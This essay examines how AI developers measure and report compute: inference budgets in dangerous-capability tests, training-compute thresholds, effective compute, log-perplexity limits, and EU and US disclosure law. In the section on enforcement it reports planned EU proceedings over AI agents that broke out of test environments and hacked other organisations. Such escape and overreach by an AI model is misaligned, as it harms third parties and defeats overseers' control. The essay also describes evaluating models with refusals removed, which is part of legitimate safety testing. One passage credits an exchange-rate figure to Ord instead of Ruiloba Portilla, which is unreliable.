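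Deep Think was a poor example for Brown's argument. Mowshowitz later learned that the upgraded mode ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer model that Google had not yet released. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2 without Deep Think. Of the 53.5 points between Gemini 3 Pro and the upgraded Deep Think, 46 came with the newer model and only 7.5 with the mode, though the mode still cut the share of failures by a third, from 22.9% to 15.4%. Brown's general point still holds, since inference budgets do change what models can do. But for a while people debated the effect of a larger budget when most of the gain came with a different model, which is a good reason for STREAM to ask for the exact version.

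Mowshowitz also argued that if Deep Think's harness was no better than what outsiders could already build, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with a harness of that quality from the start, and OpenAI and Anthropic should do the same with their models. If it was better, he argued, it needed its own tests. He added that working out how to use $1,000 of inference well is much of the difficulty, so a company that offers it as a ready-made setting gives a criminal something new. In either case, someone has to test at the high budget, and Brown's approach removes the need for a second test only if the first was thorough.

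### Cost, ordinary use and extrapolation

The obvious objection to testing at large budgets is the price. Suppose an agent uses 100 million tokens on one attempt, 97% of them input, which is about the proportion in the *Workerville* study of office agents. At Mythos 5.2's prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the attempt costs

97 × $8 + 3 × $40 = $896,

before discounts for cached text. Five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost up to $448,000. The developer pays only its own costs, which are presumably lower, and attempts that succeed early cost less. It is still a lot of compute to use before every release.

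An attacker pays much less than the evaluator, because the evaluator runs 100 tasks and the attacker needs only one target. Ten attempts would cost under $9,000. Cerruti's *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute* argues that spending heavily on inference is rational if the payoff from an attack is large enough, so a safety claim should state the level of effort to which it applies.

According to Mowshowitz, Google reported in later safety results that Deep Think was no more dangerous than plain Gemini 3.1 Pro after accounting for Deep Think's higher cost. This comparison is fair when an attacker can try again. Suppose one mode costs ten times as much as another and raises the chance of success from 20% to 60%. For the same money, an attacker could make ten attempts with the cheaper mode and have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. But the comparison doesn't work for tasks the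 cheaper mode can never do, because more attempts won't help. Google's conclusion is reassuring only if the tests included such tasks and Deep Think failed them too.

Most users will never spend $900 on one question, so a developer should test for harms that come from ordinary use, such as bad medical advice, at the budget its product normally allows. Hacking and biological weapons call for a larger test budget because a few determined people could cause most of the damage. A safety framework could specify a budget for each kind of harm, for example $5 for ordinary use and $10,000 for a well-funded group.

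The most promising way to save money is to test up to an affordable budget and extrapolate from the results. AISI found that each doubling of tokens adds roughly the same number of points, which suggests that extrapolation could work over short distances. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks within 10 million tokens and 50 within 100 million. A straight line on a logarithmic scale predicts 60 within a billion tokens, which would cost about $9,000 per attempt. With one attempt per task, random variation alone puts the 95% range of that prediction at about 47 to 73, so an evaluator with a danger threshold of 50 still would not know whether the model would cross it.

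Nobody knows how far the straight-line trend continues, either. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI describes simulated attacks on company networks in which Claude Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens. AISI expects further improvement beyond that limit but does not predict how much. Jorgensen and colleagues also could not easily predict from short runs which new tasks a model would solve with more tokens. Applying a framework that covers one specific ability, such as breaking into a power plant, requires that kind of prediction.

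A score of zero is the hardest result to extrapolate to a larger test budget. Mythos Preview did not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial control equipment. AISI warns that this does not necessarily show that the model is bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck earlier, in the ordinary office network. The model never reached the industrial stage, so an evaluator has no scores there to extrapolate from. Starting the model inside the industrial network would measure its ability better than any formula, and would probably take fewer than a billion tokens.

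Extrapolation is therefore useful for deciding when to run a test with a larger budget, but it is weak evidence for skipping that test if scores are still rising and the last one measured is close to a threshold.

### A model statement of a test budget

Everything another evaluator needs in order to repeat and compare a test fits in a short table. The numbers here are hypothetical.

| Item | Statement |
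|---|---|
| Model | Final release version, with output filters off and extra training to stop it refusing |
| Tasks | 80 hacking tasks, each with an automatic check |
| Reasoning setting | The highest available to customers |
| Tools | Command line and debugger, no internet access |
| Limit per attempt | 50 million tokens (new input, cached input and output together) or 24 hours |
| Long attempts | The model summarises its record at 200,000 tokens and can see how much of its budget is left |
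| Attempts | 5 independent attempts per task, 400 in total, each ending at the first confirmed success |
| Average use per attempt | 2.34 million new input tokens, 21.06 million cached and 0.6 million output |
| Cost | About $60 per attempt and $24,000 in total, at $8, $0.80 and $40 per million tokens respectively |
| Success rate per attempt | 21% within 1 million tokens, 34% within 10 million, 43% within 50 million |
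| Tasks solved at least once | 46 of 80 |
| Failed attempts | 150 reached the token limit, 18 reached the time limit, and the model gave up on 60 |

For an evaluator whose own limit is 10 million tokens, the relevant comparison is the 34%, not the 43%. For attackers who can try repeatedly, the relevant figure is 46 tasks out of 80. The 43% is a lower bound, because 150 attempts ran out of tokens and the result rose 9 points over the last fivefold increase in budget.

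The statement leaves out FLOP on purpose, because a reader could estimate the model's active parameter count by dividing the FLOP per attempt by twice the number of uncached tokens. Developers of closed models usually keep that count secret.

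## What a compute figure says about capability

If every developer published the training compute of its models, using the same formula and the same rule about what to count, readers could rank the models by compute. Whether that ranking would match a ranking by capability depends a lot on whether one company trained all the models.

Within one company's models, trained with one method, the match can be close. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, describes such a series in Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). It trained four models with roughly 10^21, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP and measured how well each predicted private code that it had not seen. The error fell at every step, from 0.246 bits per byte to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. (A byte is about one character of code, and a lower number means better predictions.)

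Compute and score correspond much less closely between companies. The base model of DeepSeek V4 Pro also scored 0.202 on that code, but Magic estimates that it took almost 50 times as much compute as Magic needed for the same score. A ranking by compute would put DeepSeek's model above all four of Magic's, even though the largest of those predicted the code better. Magic made these measurements itself and had another company, Fireworks, check the scores of the open models in the comparison, but not those of its own models.

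### Training compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler want regulators to use training compute as an initial filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny, and to base decisions about safeguards on tests of those models. This doesn't require compute to rank models accurately, because an initial filter only has to get large differences right. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP is very likely to be more capable than one trained with 10^23 in the same year, even if one developer's methods are several times better than the other's.

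A compute figure is available before there is a model to test. It also rises with cost, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies that could never afford a training run that large. In principle, an outsider can check the figure against records of chip use.

It is worse for the filter to miss a dangerous model than to select a harmless one, because perhaps nobody will then test for the danger. Selecting a harmless model only leads the developer to run some unnecessary tests.

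Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, thought compute thresholds would miss too many risky models. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that developers were getting more capability from less compute through better data, fine-tuning, distillation, tools and step-by-step reasoning, most of which add little or nothing to training compute. In one of her examples, Meta's Llama 3 8B, released in 2024, beat Falcon 180B, a 2023 model from Abu Dhabi, on a public leaderboard with less than a twentieth of the parameters. She also argued that scaling laws predict a model's average error, not which abilities it will have, so there was no good basis for saying that danger begins at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

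Falcon 180B and Llama 3 8B differ less in training compute than in size. Falcon was pretrained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama on about 15 trillion, so 6 × P × D gives 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for Falcon and 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama. Llama, the better model, used about a fifth of Falcon's compute. Ranking the two by compute would still put the weaker model first, but a regulator could allow for a factor of five by setting the threshold lower.

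A model trained with much less compute can outperform one trained with more. In Guedes de Souza and Panisson's tests on school mathematics, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b clearly beat Llama 3.3 70B when both could write up to 1,024 tokens. Epoch AI puts the training compute of gpt-oss-20b at 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP. Llama 3.3 70B, which was only eight months older, was pretrained on about 15 trillion tokens and took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than 11 times as much.

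A better model has probably also used less compute than an earlier one from the same company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, the better model, took less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Earlier GPT generations each used roughly a hundred times as much compute as the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an October 2025 article on an AI news site. At that pace, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that such a run would have been irresponsible because it would have occupied around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months. The EU's filter would probably still have selected both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, since outside estimates put both above 10^25 FLOP.

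Hooker agrees with Heim and Koessler that the link between compute and capability is loose and changes over time. How much change a law's compute threshold can tolerate depends on what the law is for. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a developer can match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP using 10^24 FLOP about two years later. Raising the threshold as the largest training runs grow suits a regulator who wants to watch the most advanced models, but not one who is worried about a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because that ability is just as dangerous in a model trained with less compute.

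### Exchanging training for inference

A developer can sometimes get the same result from a model with less training by letting it compute for longer on each answer. *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference* (Villalobos and Atkinson, Epoch AI, 2023) estimates that a developer could cut training compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times more compute for inference.

Whether it is worthwhile to train with less compute and use more at inference depends on the number of answers. Suppose a model trained with 10^25 FLOP uses 10^14 FLOP per answer, which is about what a model with 50 billion active parameters needs to write 1,000 tokens. By Villalobos and Atkinson's estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could do as well using 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP per answer. The developer saves 9 × 10^24 FLOP on training, and the extra inference uses up that saving after 10 billion answers at 10^15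 FLOP each, or about 900 million at 10^16. A company with hundreds of millions of users would soon use more compute in total than it would have with the larger training run. A group that wants a few thousand very good answers would keep nearly all of the saving.

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that scaling up inference could undermine thresholds based on training compute. If inference adds capability more efficiently than training does, developers will move compute to inference, and a model's training compute will be a poorer guide to what it can do in use. Someone could train a model with 10^24 FLOP, well below the legal thresholds, and give it enough inference compute to perform like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

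In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) looked for evidence of this in public test results. He was a fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has proposed an international agreement to prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Cheap substitutes for training would be a serious problem for that proposal. He matched Epoch's training compute figures with scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking company. He then grouped the models by training compute and averaged each group's ten best scores at each level of token use.

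On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, one group reached a score of 70% with 111,300 tokens. A group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that saving one order of magnitude of training compute costs about 1.4 orders of inference, but his own token counts give a lower number:

1,600,000 ÷ 111,300 ≈ 14.4, and log10(14.4) ≈ 1.16.

Fourteen times as many tokens is an increase of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. An exchange rate of 1.4 would mean 25 times as many, so Ord may have turned "14 times" into "1.4 orders" by mistake. Both rates fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range, so his figure agrees with theirs either way, as he claims. But the difference grows over a larger jump. If the rate stayed constant, getting from 10^24 to 10^27 in Ord's example would take about 3,000 times as many tokens at a rate of 1.16 and about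 16,000 times as many at 1.4.

The rate is quite uncertain, whichever number is right. Each of his groups covers half an order of magnitude of training compute, so two models from groups whose lower limits are ten times apart could differ by as little as 0.5 orders of magnitude or as much as 1.5. That alone would allow a rate from about 0.8 to 2.3. Most of the training figures for closed models are also outside estimates, and even the figures for open models can be quite inaccurate. He uses 4.94 × 10^24 FLOP for gpt-oss-120b, nearly double the 2.6 × 10^24 calculated from OpenAI's chip-hours at 35% utilisation.

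He also counts tokens, although the question is about FLOP. If the models with more training had three times as many active parameters, each of their tokens took three times as much compute. The less-trained models would then have needed 14.4 times as many tokens but only 4.8 times as many FLOP, a difference of 0.7 orders of magnitude. Inference would then be a better substitute for training than his figure suggests, which would strengthen Ord's argument.

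A bigger problem is that the exchange rate was not measured in a controlled experiment, which would train one kind of model at several levels of compute, give each version several inference budgets, and keep everything else the same. Ruiloba Portilla compares models that different companies released at different times, with different data and post-training. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if his token counts cover one pass through the test, the better-trained group used about 560 tokens per question and the other about 8,100. The shorter length looks typical of ordinary chat models and the longer of reasoning models. If so, much of the effect comes from how developers trained the second group, and making a chat model write 14 times as much would not reproduce it.

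No single exchange rate between training compute and tokens would apply to every task. On a test of reasoning over long documents, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP needed about ten times as many tokens as those trained with 10^24 to 10^25, a rate of one for one. Ruiloba Portilla also compared OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the larger trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as many points from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more. Both comparisons use only two reasoning settings per model, so the 5.15 figure could easily change with more data.

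His most reassuring finding for supporters of thresholds is that, in every half-year of releases he examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. Models with more training compute also scored higher at any number of tokens. He takes this as evidence that training compute limits what inference can add. That seems plausible for exam questions, although scores can also level off because the test has few hard questions left. The evidence is much weaker for hacking, where AISI found success rates still rising at 50 million tokens per attempt. His data also leave out making repeated attempts and choosing the best, which is how an attacker who can check the results would probably use extra compute.

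### Inference as a source of training data

Ord also argues that a developer can use inference to improve a model before release. The model reasons at great length to produce better answers than it would normally give. The developer trains it to give those answers straight away, then repeats the process with the improved model. Researchers call this iterated distillation and amplification, and AlphaGo Zero learned Go in much this way. The training builds the improvement into the model's parameters, so later users get it without the long reasoning it first required.

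The EU's cumulative total includes the compute used to generate private answers. Counting rules that leave out synthetic data include only the compute used to train on those answers, so they would miss most of this work.

Ruiloba Portilla finds this argument harder to dismiss than the one about inference after release, but his evidence for it is indirect. Developers increasingly train smaller models on more data than the "Chinchilla" rule recommends. DeepMind published this rule in 2022 for dividing training compute between parameters and tokens. Relative to the size it recommends, models have shrunk by about 42% a year, which makes inference cheaper. The cost of reaching a given score on Artificial Analysis's main index fell by a median factor of 73 a year. That rate is very uncertain. His weighted average is a factor of 32,000 a year with every score level included, and 27 without the level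 that contains o1, OpenAI's expensive first reasoning model.

Cheaper inference would make the loop easier to run, but developers also want it for serving customers, so falling inference costs are poor evidence that anyone is running the loop. These falling costs are also for answers of a fixed quality, while the loop needs answers better than the model can already give and a reliable way to recognise them. The rules of Go determine who won, and a program can check much of mathematics and coding, but there is no similar test for a business plan.

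Not every developer pretrains on machine-written text. Microsoft AI used no data from language models to pretrain MAI-Thinking-1, and it tried to remove machine-written text from the data it collected. The model did learn from its own attempts later during reinforcement learning.

### Effective compute

Effective compute adjusts training compute for better methods. It is the compute that an older reference method would have needed to get the same result:

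effective compute = C × G, where G = C_ref ÷ C.

C is the compute a developer actually used, C_ref is what the reference method would have needed, and G is the efficiency gain. To find C_ref, the developer trains a series of models with the reference method and fits a scaling law to their errors. jianyuh (2026), in reading notes on Microsoft AI's technical report, gives the law that Microsoft AI fits:

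L = A × C^(−α) + E

L is the prediction error. E is a floor that no amount of compute can get below, because text is never fully predictable, and A and α describe how quickly the error approaches it. Solving for compute gives

C_ref = (A ÷ (L − E))^(1/α).

Microsoft AI tests a proposed improvement on models of increasing size, at a fixed number of tokens per parameter, because a change that helps small models may not help large ones.

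Suppose the floor is 0.50 and α is 0.1, and the reference method reaches an error of 0.80 with 10^25 FLOP. A new method reaches 0.75 with the same compute. The error above the floor has dropped from 0.30 to 0.25, so the reference method would have needed

10^25 × (0.30 ÷ 0.25)^10 ≈ 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

The new model's effective compute is 6.2 × 10^25, and the gain G is 6.2. But nobody can observe the floor directly. If it were 0.60 and α were unchanged, the same two measurements would give a G of (0.20 ÷ 0.15)^10, or about 18.

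Without a reference series, people multiply training compute by an estimate of yearly algorithmic progress. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, OpenAI, 2020) found a halving every 16 months in image recognition. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in early 2025 that the efficiency gain had reached about four times a year. A more recent comparison, cited by Magic, found Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 to be 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which was released about a year earlier.

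The table applies these rates to a model trained with 10^25 FLOP and measures it against the methods of two years before.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Effective compute, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown (images) | 1.7 times | 2.8 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 | 2.5 times | 6.3 × 10^25 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 8.0 × 10^25 |
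| Amodei's guess | 4 times | 1.6 × 10^26 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 2.8 × 10^26 |

The largest of the six estimates is ten times the smallest. A law with a threshold of 10^26 effective FLOP would cover this model under two of them. The interval from Ho and colleagues spans most of that range, so the disagreement is not just between old and new studies.

A yearly average also hides differences between models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that some of the most important improvements save proportionally more compute in larger models. A gain measured on small models may therefore not match the gain on a frontier model.

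The choice of test can matter even more. Magic calculates a gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro of 21 times on mathematics papers, 48 times on engineering papers and 120 times on computer science papers. If those multipliers hold for Magic's 10^23 FLOP model, its effective compute in DeepSeek's terms is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP on the mathematics papers and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on the computer science papers. Magic says it wants to build the best model for coding and AI research and gives less priority to subjects such as local news, so the uneven gains may partly reflect its training data.

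The adjustment makes a large difference for Microsoft's newer base model. According to Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft muscle ses modèles IA avec MAI-Base-2*, Microsoft pretrained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days. Assuming the 20% utilisation that Microsoft reported for MAI-Base-1, that comes to 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, about four times the earlier model's pretraining compute. Microsoft also claims that the new model is 6.3 to 12.7 times as efficient as the old one. If so, its effective compute in MAI-Base-1's terms would be between 1.7 × 10^26 and 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP, or 27 to 54 times that of MAI-Base-1.

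Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used effective compute to help decide when models needed testing. The first version, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. The October 2024 version called for a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had accumulated. The timing of the fourfold trigger depended heavily on the estimate of algorithmic progress. If a developer's raw compute stayed constant, algorithmic progress alone would quadruple its effective compute in 12 months at Amodei's rate, 16 months at Ho and colleagues' central rate and 32 months at Hernandez and Brown's.

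The 2024 policy also used effective compute to define a dangerous acceleration of AI research. Anthropic estimated that the effective compute of the best models had grown about 35-fold a year between 2018 and 2024. A roughly thousandfold increase in one year, equal to two years of growth at that rate, would pass the threshold.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around periodic risk reports and safety roadmaps, and appears to have dropped the fourfold trigger. In its more recent system cards, Anthropic still assesses whether AI has doubled the pace of progress, which is the same idea as fitting two years of growth into one, but the assessment no longer depends on a single calculation of effective compute.

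### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

A developer can instead publish its models' prediction error. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the log-perplexity of the company's base models from GPT-3.5 onward. To calculate it, OpenAI takes the probability a model gave to each actual next token in a text the model had not trained on, and averages the negative logarithms of those probabilities. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would score 0.69, using natural logarithms.

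The table gives Pachocki's approximate figures, with each one converted back into a typical (geometric mean) probability for the right token.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | Abilities that Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Recent models | Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Major advances in hacking and mathematics |
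| One recent model | 0.76 | 47% | Solutions to open mathematical problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The differences look small for such large changes in ability, and Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at each level. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He attributes the faster progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in small part to automated research.

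The test text is OpenAI's own code, which Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes as a fixed snapshot that the company kept out of training. Because the code is private, a model is less likely to have trained on it, but outsiders can't repeat the test without OpenAI's permission. The test covers only one kind of text, and Pachocki warns that code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on. If OpenAI's own models wrote some of the code, later models of the same family might also predict it unusually well.

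Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on log-perplexity and other measures. They would promise not to train past a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring their models. His example of such a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad behaviour. The PYMNTS article *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* points out that he did not propose a first limit or a date.

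A limit on log-perplexity has one advantage over a limit on training compute. If a developer found a way to train equally good models with a tenth of the compute, it could train much better models under the same compute limit, but a log-perplexity limit would still hold it to the same prediction error.

Pachocki lists four weaknesses:

- developers use different test sets and training data, which makes their scores hard to compare;
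- log-perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about;
- it leaves out progress after pretraining, such as learning to reason at length;
- nobody knows the floor, and as models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will go with larger gains in capability.

Microsoft compared one of its models with an OpenAI model on the same test set. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, announced a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, apparently the same model as MAI-Base-2, and said this was close to the score of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mowshowitz, who quotes the statement in full, notes that the scores are directly comparable because Microsoft used OpenAI's test set, with permission, and the same tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens). Suleyman called this access a special case and said developers would need other test sets to compare models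 more widely.

Log-perplexity can rank two models in the wrong order if they use different tokenisers. Suppose both models read the same 1,000 bytes of code. Model A's tokeniser splits the code into 250 tokens, and its log-perplexity is 0.80 per token, so its total error is 250 × 0.80 = 200. Model B's tokeniser splits it into 200 tokens, and its log-perplexity is 0.95, so its total error is 190. Model B predicts the code better despite its higher log-perplexity. Dividing each total by the number of bytes, and by 0.693 to convert it into bits, gives 0.289 bits per byte for A and 0.274 for B, which ranks them correctly. Suleyman suggested that developers report bits per byte for this reason, and Magic already does.

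OpenAI's series may have this problem, because the company changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for the change. He also reports that Ord suspects the shape of OpenAI's graph is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, partly because OpenAI admits to having little held-out data.

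The objection about post-training is more serious, and OpenAI's graph supports it. Mowshowitz reads the graph as showing little difference in log-perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, so nearly all of that progress must have come from post-training and longer reasoning. An agreement among developers in 2023 to stop at GPT-4's log-perplexity would have prevented little of what OpenAI achieved by the end of 2025. Mowshowitz still wants every developer to publish its scores, even in forms that outsiders can't compare, because the trend within one company's models is informative.

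A binding limit would also change how developers behave. A company close to a limit measured on code could leave some code out of pretraining, which would worsen the model's score, and then teach the model to program after pretraining. Negotiators could make this harder by using several kinds of text and keeping the test sets secret from developers, but they would still need separate limits for post-training and inference.

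Readers could learn more from a log-perplexity score if developers published training compute beside it. Microsoft has published the chips used and days of training for MAI-Base-2 along with its score, so a reader can estimate that the model took a few times 10^25 FLOP to reach 0.819. GPT-5.6 Sol's base model predicts OpenAI's code about as well as MAI-Base-2 does, but OpenAI has not published the model's training compute, so outsiders cannot tell which company needed less compute to reach that level.

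## Legal duties to report compute and the case for confidentiality

OpenAI has not publicly disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-5.6 Sol, but any company that sells a model in the EU must report the model's training compute to the European Commission if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP. European law guarantees this figure only to regulators, although the public and companies that build products on someone else's model also have uses for it.

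### Notifying the Commission

A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model passes the systemic-risk threshold or the provider learns that it will. That period can begin before training starts. The Commission expects providers to estimate a model's cumulative training compute before the main pretraining run, because they have to reserve the chips in advance.

The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it. The Commission accepts an error of 30%, so the reported number is less precise than two significant figures imply.

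A provider can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and should be exempt from the extra duties, but they apply in the meantime. It must support this argument with benchmark results or forecasts, and the Commission strongly advises it to add the number of parameters and training examples and details of the architecture. So a company that contests its classification may have to reveal more than a company that accepts it. If a provider fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can classify the model itself and fine the provider.

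Very little of what providers report to the European Commission reaches the public. They file their notifications through EU SEND, a platform the Commission uses to keep them confidential. The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. A model's place on that list doesn't prove that it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can also designate models trained with less.

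### The Model Documentation Form

Providers of general-purpose models below 10^25 FLOP have a separate duty to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI of the AI Act, this documentation must include the computational resources used for training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. For models with systemic risk, the annex also requires a detailed description of how the provider evaluated them. This gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, grounds to ask about test budgets.

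The European Commission exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk if their developers publish the parameters and certain other information. Models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, puts the annex's requirements into a form. That form, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, specifies who may receive each item. The table shows the rows related to compute.

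| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 100 to 500 billion | The same range |
| Size of the training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | – |
| Training time | Days elapsed, and chip-days by type of chip | A range, such as 1 to 3 months | – |
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | – |
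| Energy used for training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | – |
| Inference compute for a stated task | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | – |

Providers have to document all of this, but they don't have to publish it, or send it to the authorities unless the AI Office asks. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. A provider could therefore keep a complete and accurate record of its training compute for years without anyone outside the company reading it.

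Companies that build on a model receive their part of the form without asking, but it contains no compute figure. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a company that modifies a model heavily needs to compare its own compute with the original model's. If it can't estimate the original model's compute, it must use a limit that can be 70 times stricter. The form doesn't allow a good estimate, because a range of 100 to 500 billion parameters is too wide, the range covers total rather than active parameters, and the number of training tokens is missing. A provider could solve this without publishing anything by answering yes or no when a customer asks whether a planned modification would exceed a third of the original compute. Each answer would reveal only whether the original compute was above or below a certain amount.

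The inference row gives away more than it appears to. The form asks for the FLOP that the model needs for a task the provider describes, such as generating 100,000 tokens. For a model with 50 billion active parameters, that is roughly

2 × (50 × 10^9) × 10^5 = 10^16 FLOP,

and anyone who sees 10^16 can do the calculation backwards. National authorities, which get only a range for total parameters, could thus work out the active parameters quite closely. If the form also told them that the model had trained on 3 × 10^13 tokens, once each, the architecture method would give 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The official entry for training compute would be much vaguer. An entry of "10^25" doesn't show whether a model is above the threshold or, like this one, slightly below it.

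This row measures the compute used for a fixed task. It doesn't show how many tokens the provider generates in a month, how much inference its own staff use, or how much inference it allowed in a safety test. The AI Office would have to request more information to answer the questions about inference that matter most for safety.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In serious cases it can restrict a model's availability in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover.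 Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so 3% of its full-year revenue would be more than $1 billion.

Some large developers have not agreed to use the Commission's form. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the companies that signed the Code of Practice. Elon Musk's X signed only the chapter on safety and security, which does not contain the form, and Meta did not sign any of the code. The AI Act still requires both companies to keep the documentation, but they can choose another way to present it.

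The AI Office sent its first requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* to 24 August. The Commission has not named the recipients. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes the requests as preliminary to any formal investigation.

According to Mondaq, one set of questions covered security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Neither set is reported to have included a request for compute figures. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties, and that the AI Office expects companies to have checked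 whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk. A company has to estimate its training compute to check this, so compute may have come up indirectly.

The first formal cases will probably concern escaped AI agents rather than compute reporting. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December 2026 that the Commission planned proceedings over incidents in which the two companies' agents broke out of test environments and hacked other organisations. The Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Compute could matter here because agents can do more damage when more of them run for longer, but nothing in the article suggests that the Commission is asking about compute.

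A company could misreport its compute for a long time before anyone noticed. Employees are the most likely to complain, and Mätzler notes that the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers. Companies that build on a model can complain too, but they have no right to see the compute figure, so they would struggle to show that it was wrong.

### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53 doesn't require developers to report compute figures such as the FLOP used in training or the budget of a safety test. Its threshold of 10^26 operations determines which developers it covers. Before releasing a new frontier model, a covered developer must publish a report with the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and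 summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, including the results and how far outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

Readers can't safely infer from such a report that a model passed 10^26 operations. The law requires a report only for models above that threshold, but companies published system cards long before the law existed, so a report may be voluntary.

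New York's RAISE Act, as amended in March 2026, takes its definition of a covered model and most of its reporting duties from California's law. It does not appear to require a compute figure either. A developer covered by both laws could comply fully and leave readers knowing only that its training compute exceeded 10^26 operations.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government about training runs above 10^26 operations and very large computing clusters. The reports were not public, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

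### The developers' case for confidentiality

When OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, it cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Lobbyists made a more specific case while the EU was drafting its form. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to fields that "implicate trade secrets without clear value for regulatory outcomes", including exact counts of training data, methods for generating synthetic data, and inference compute. It did not object to reporting training compute to regulators.

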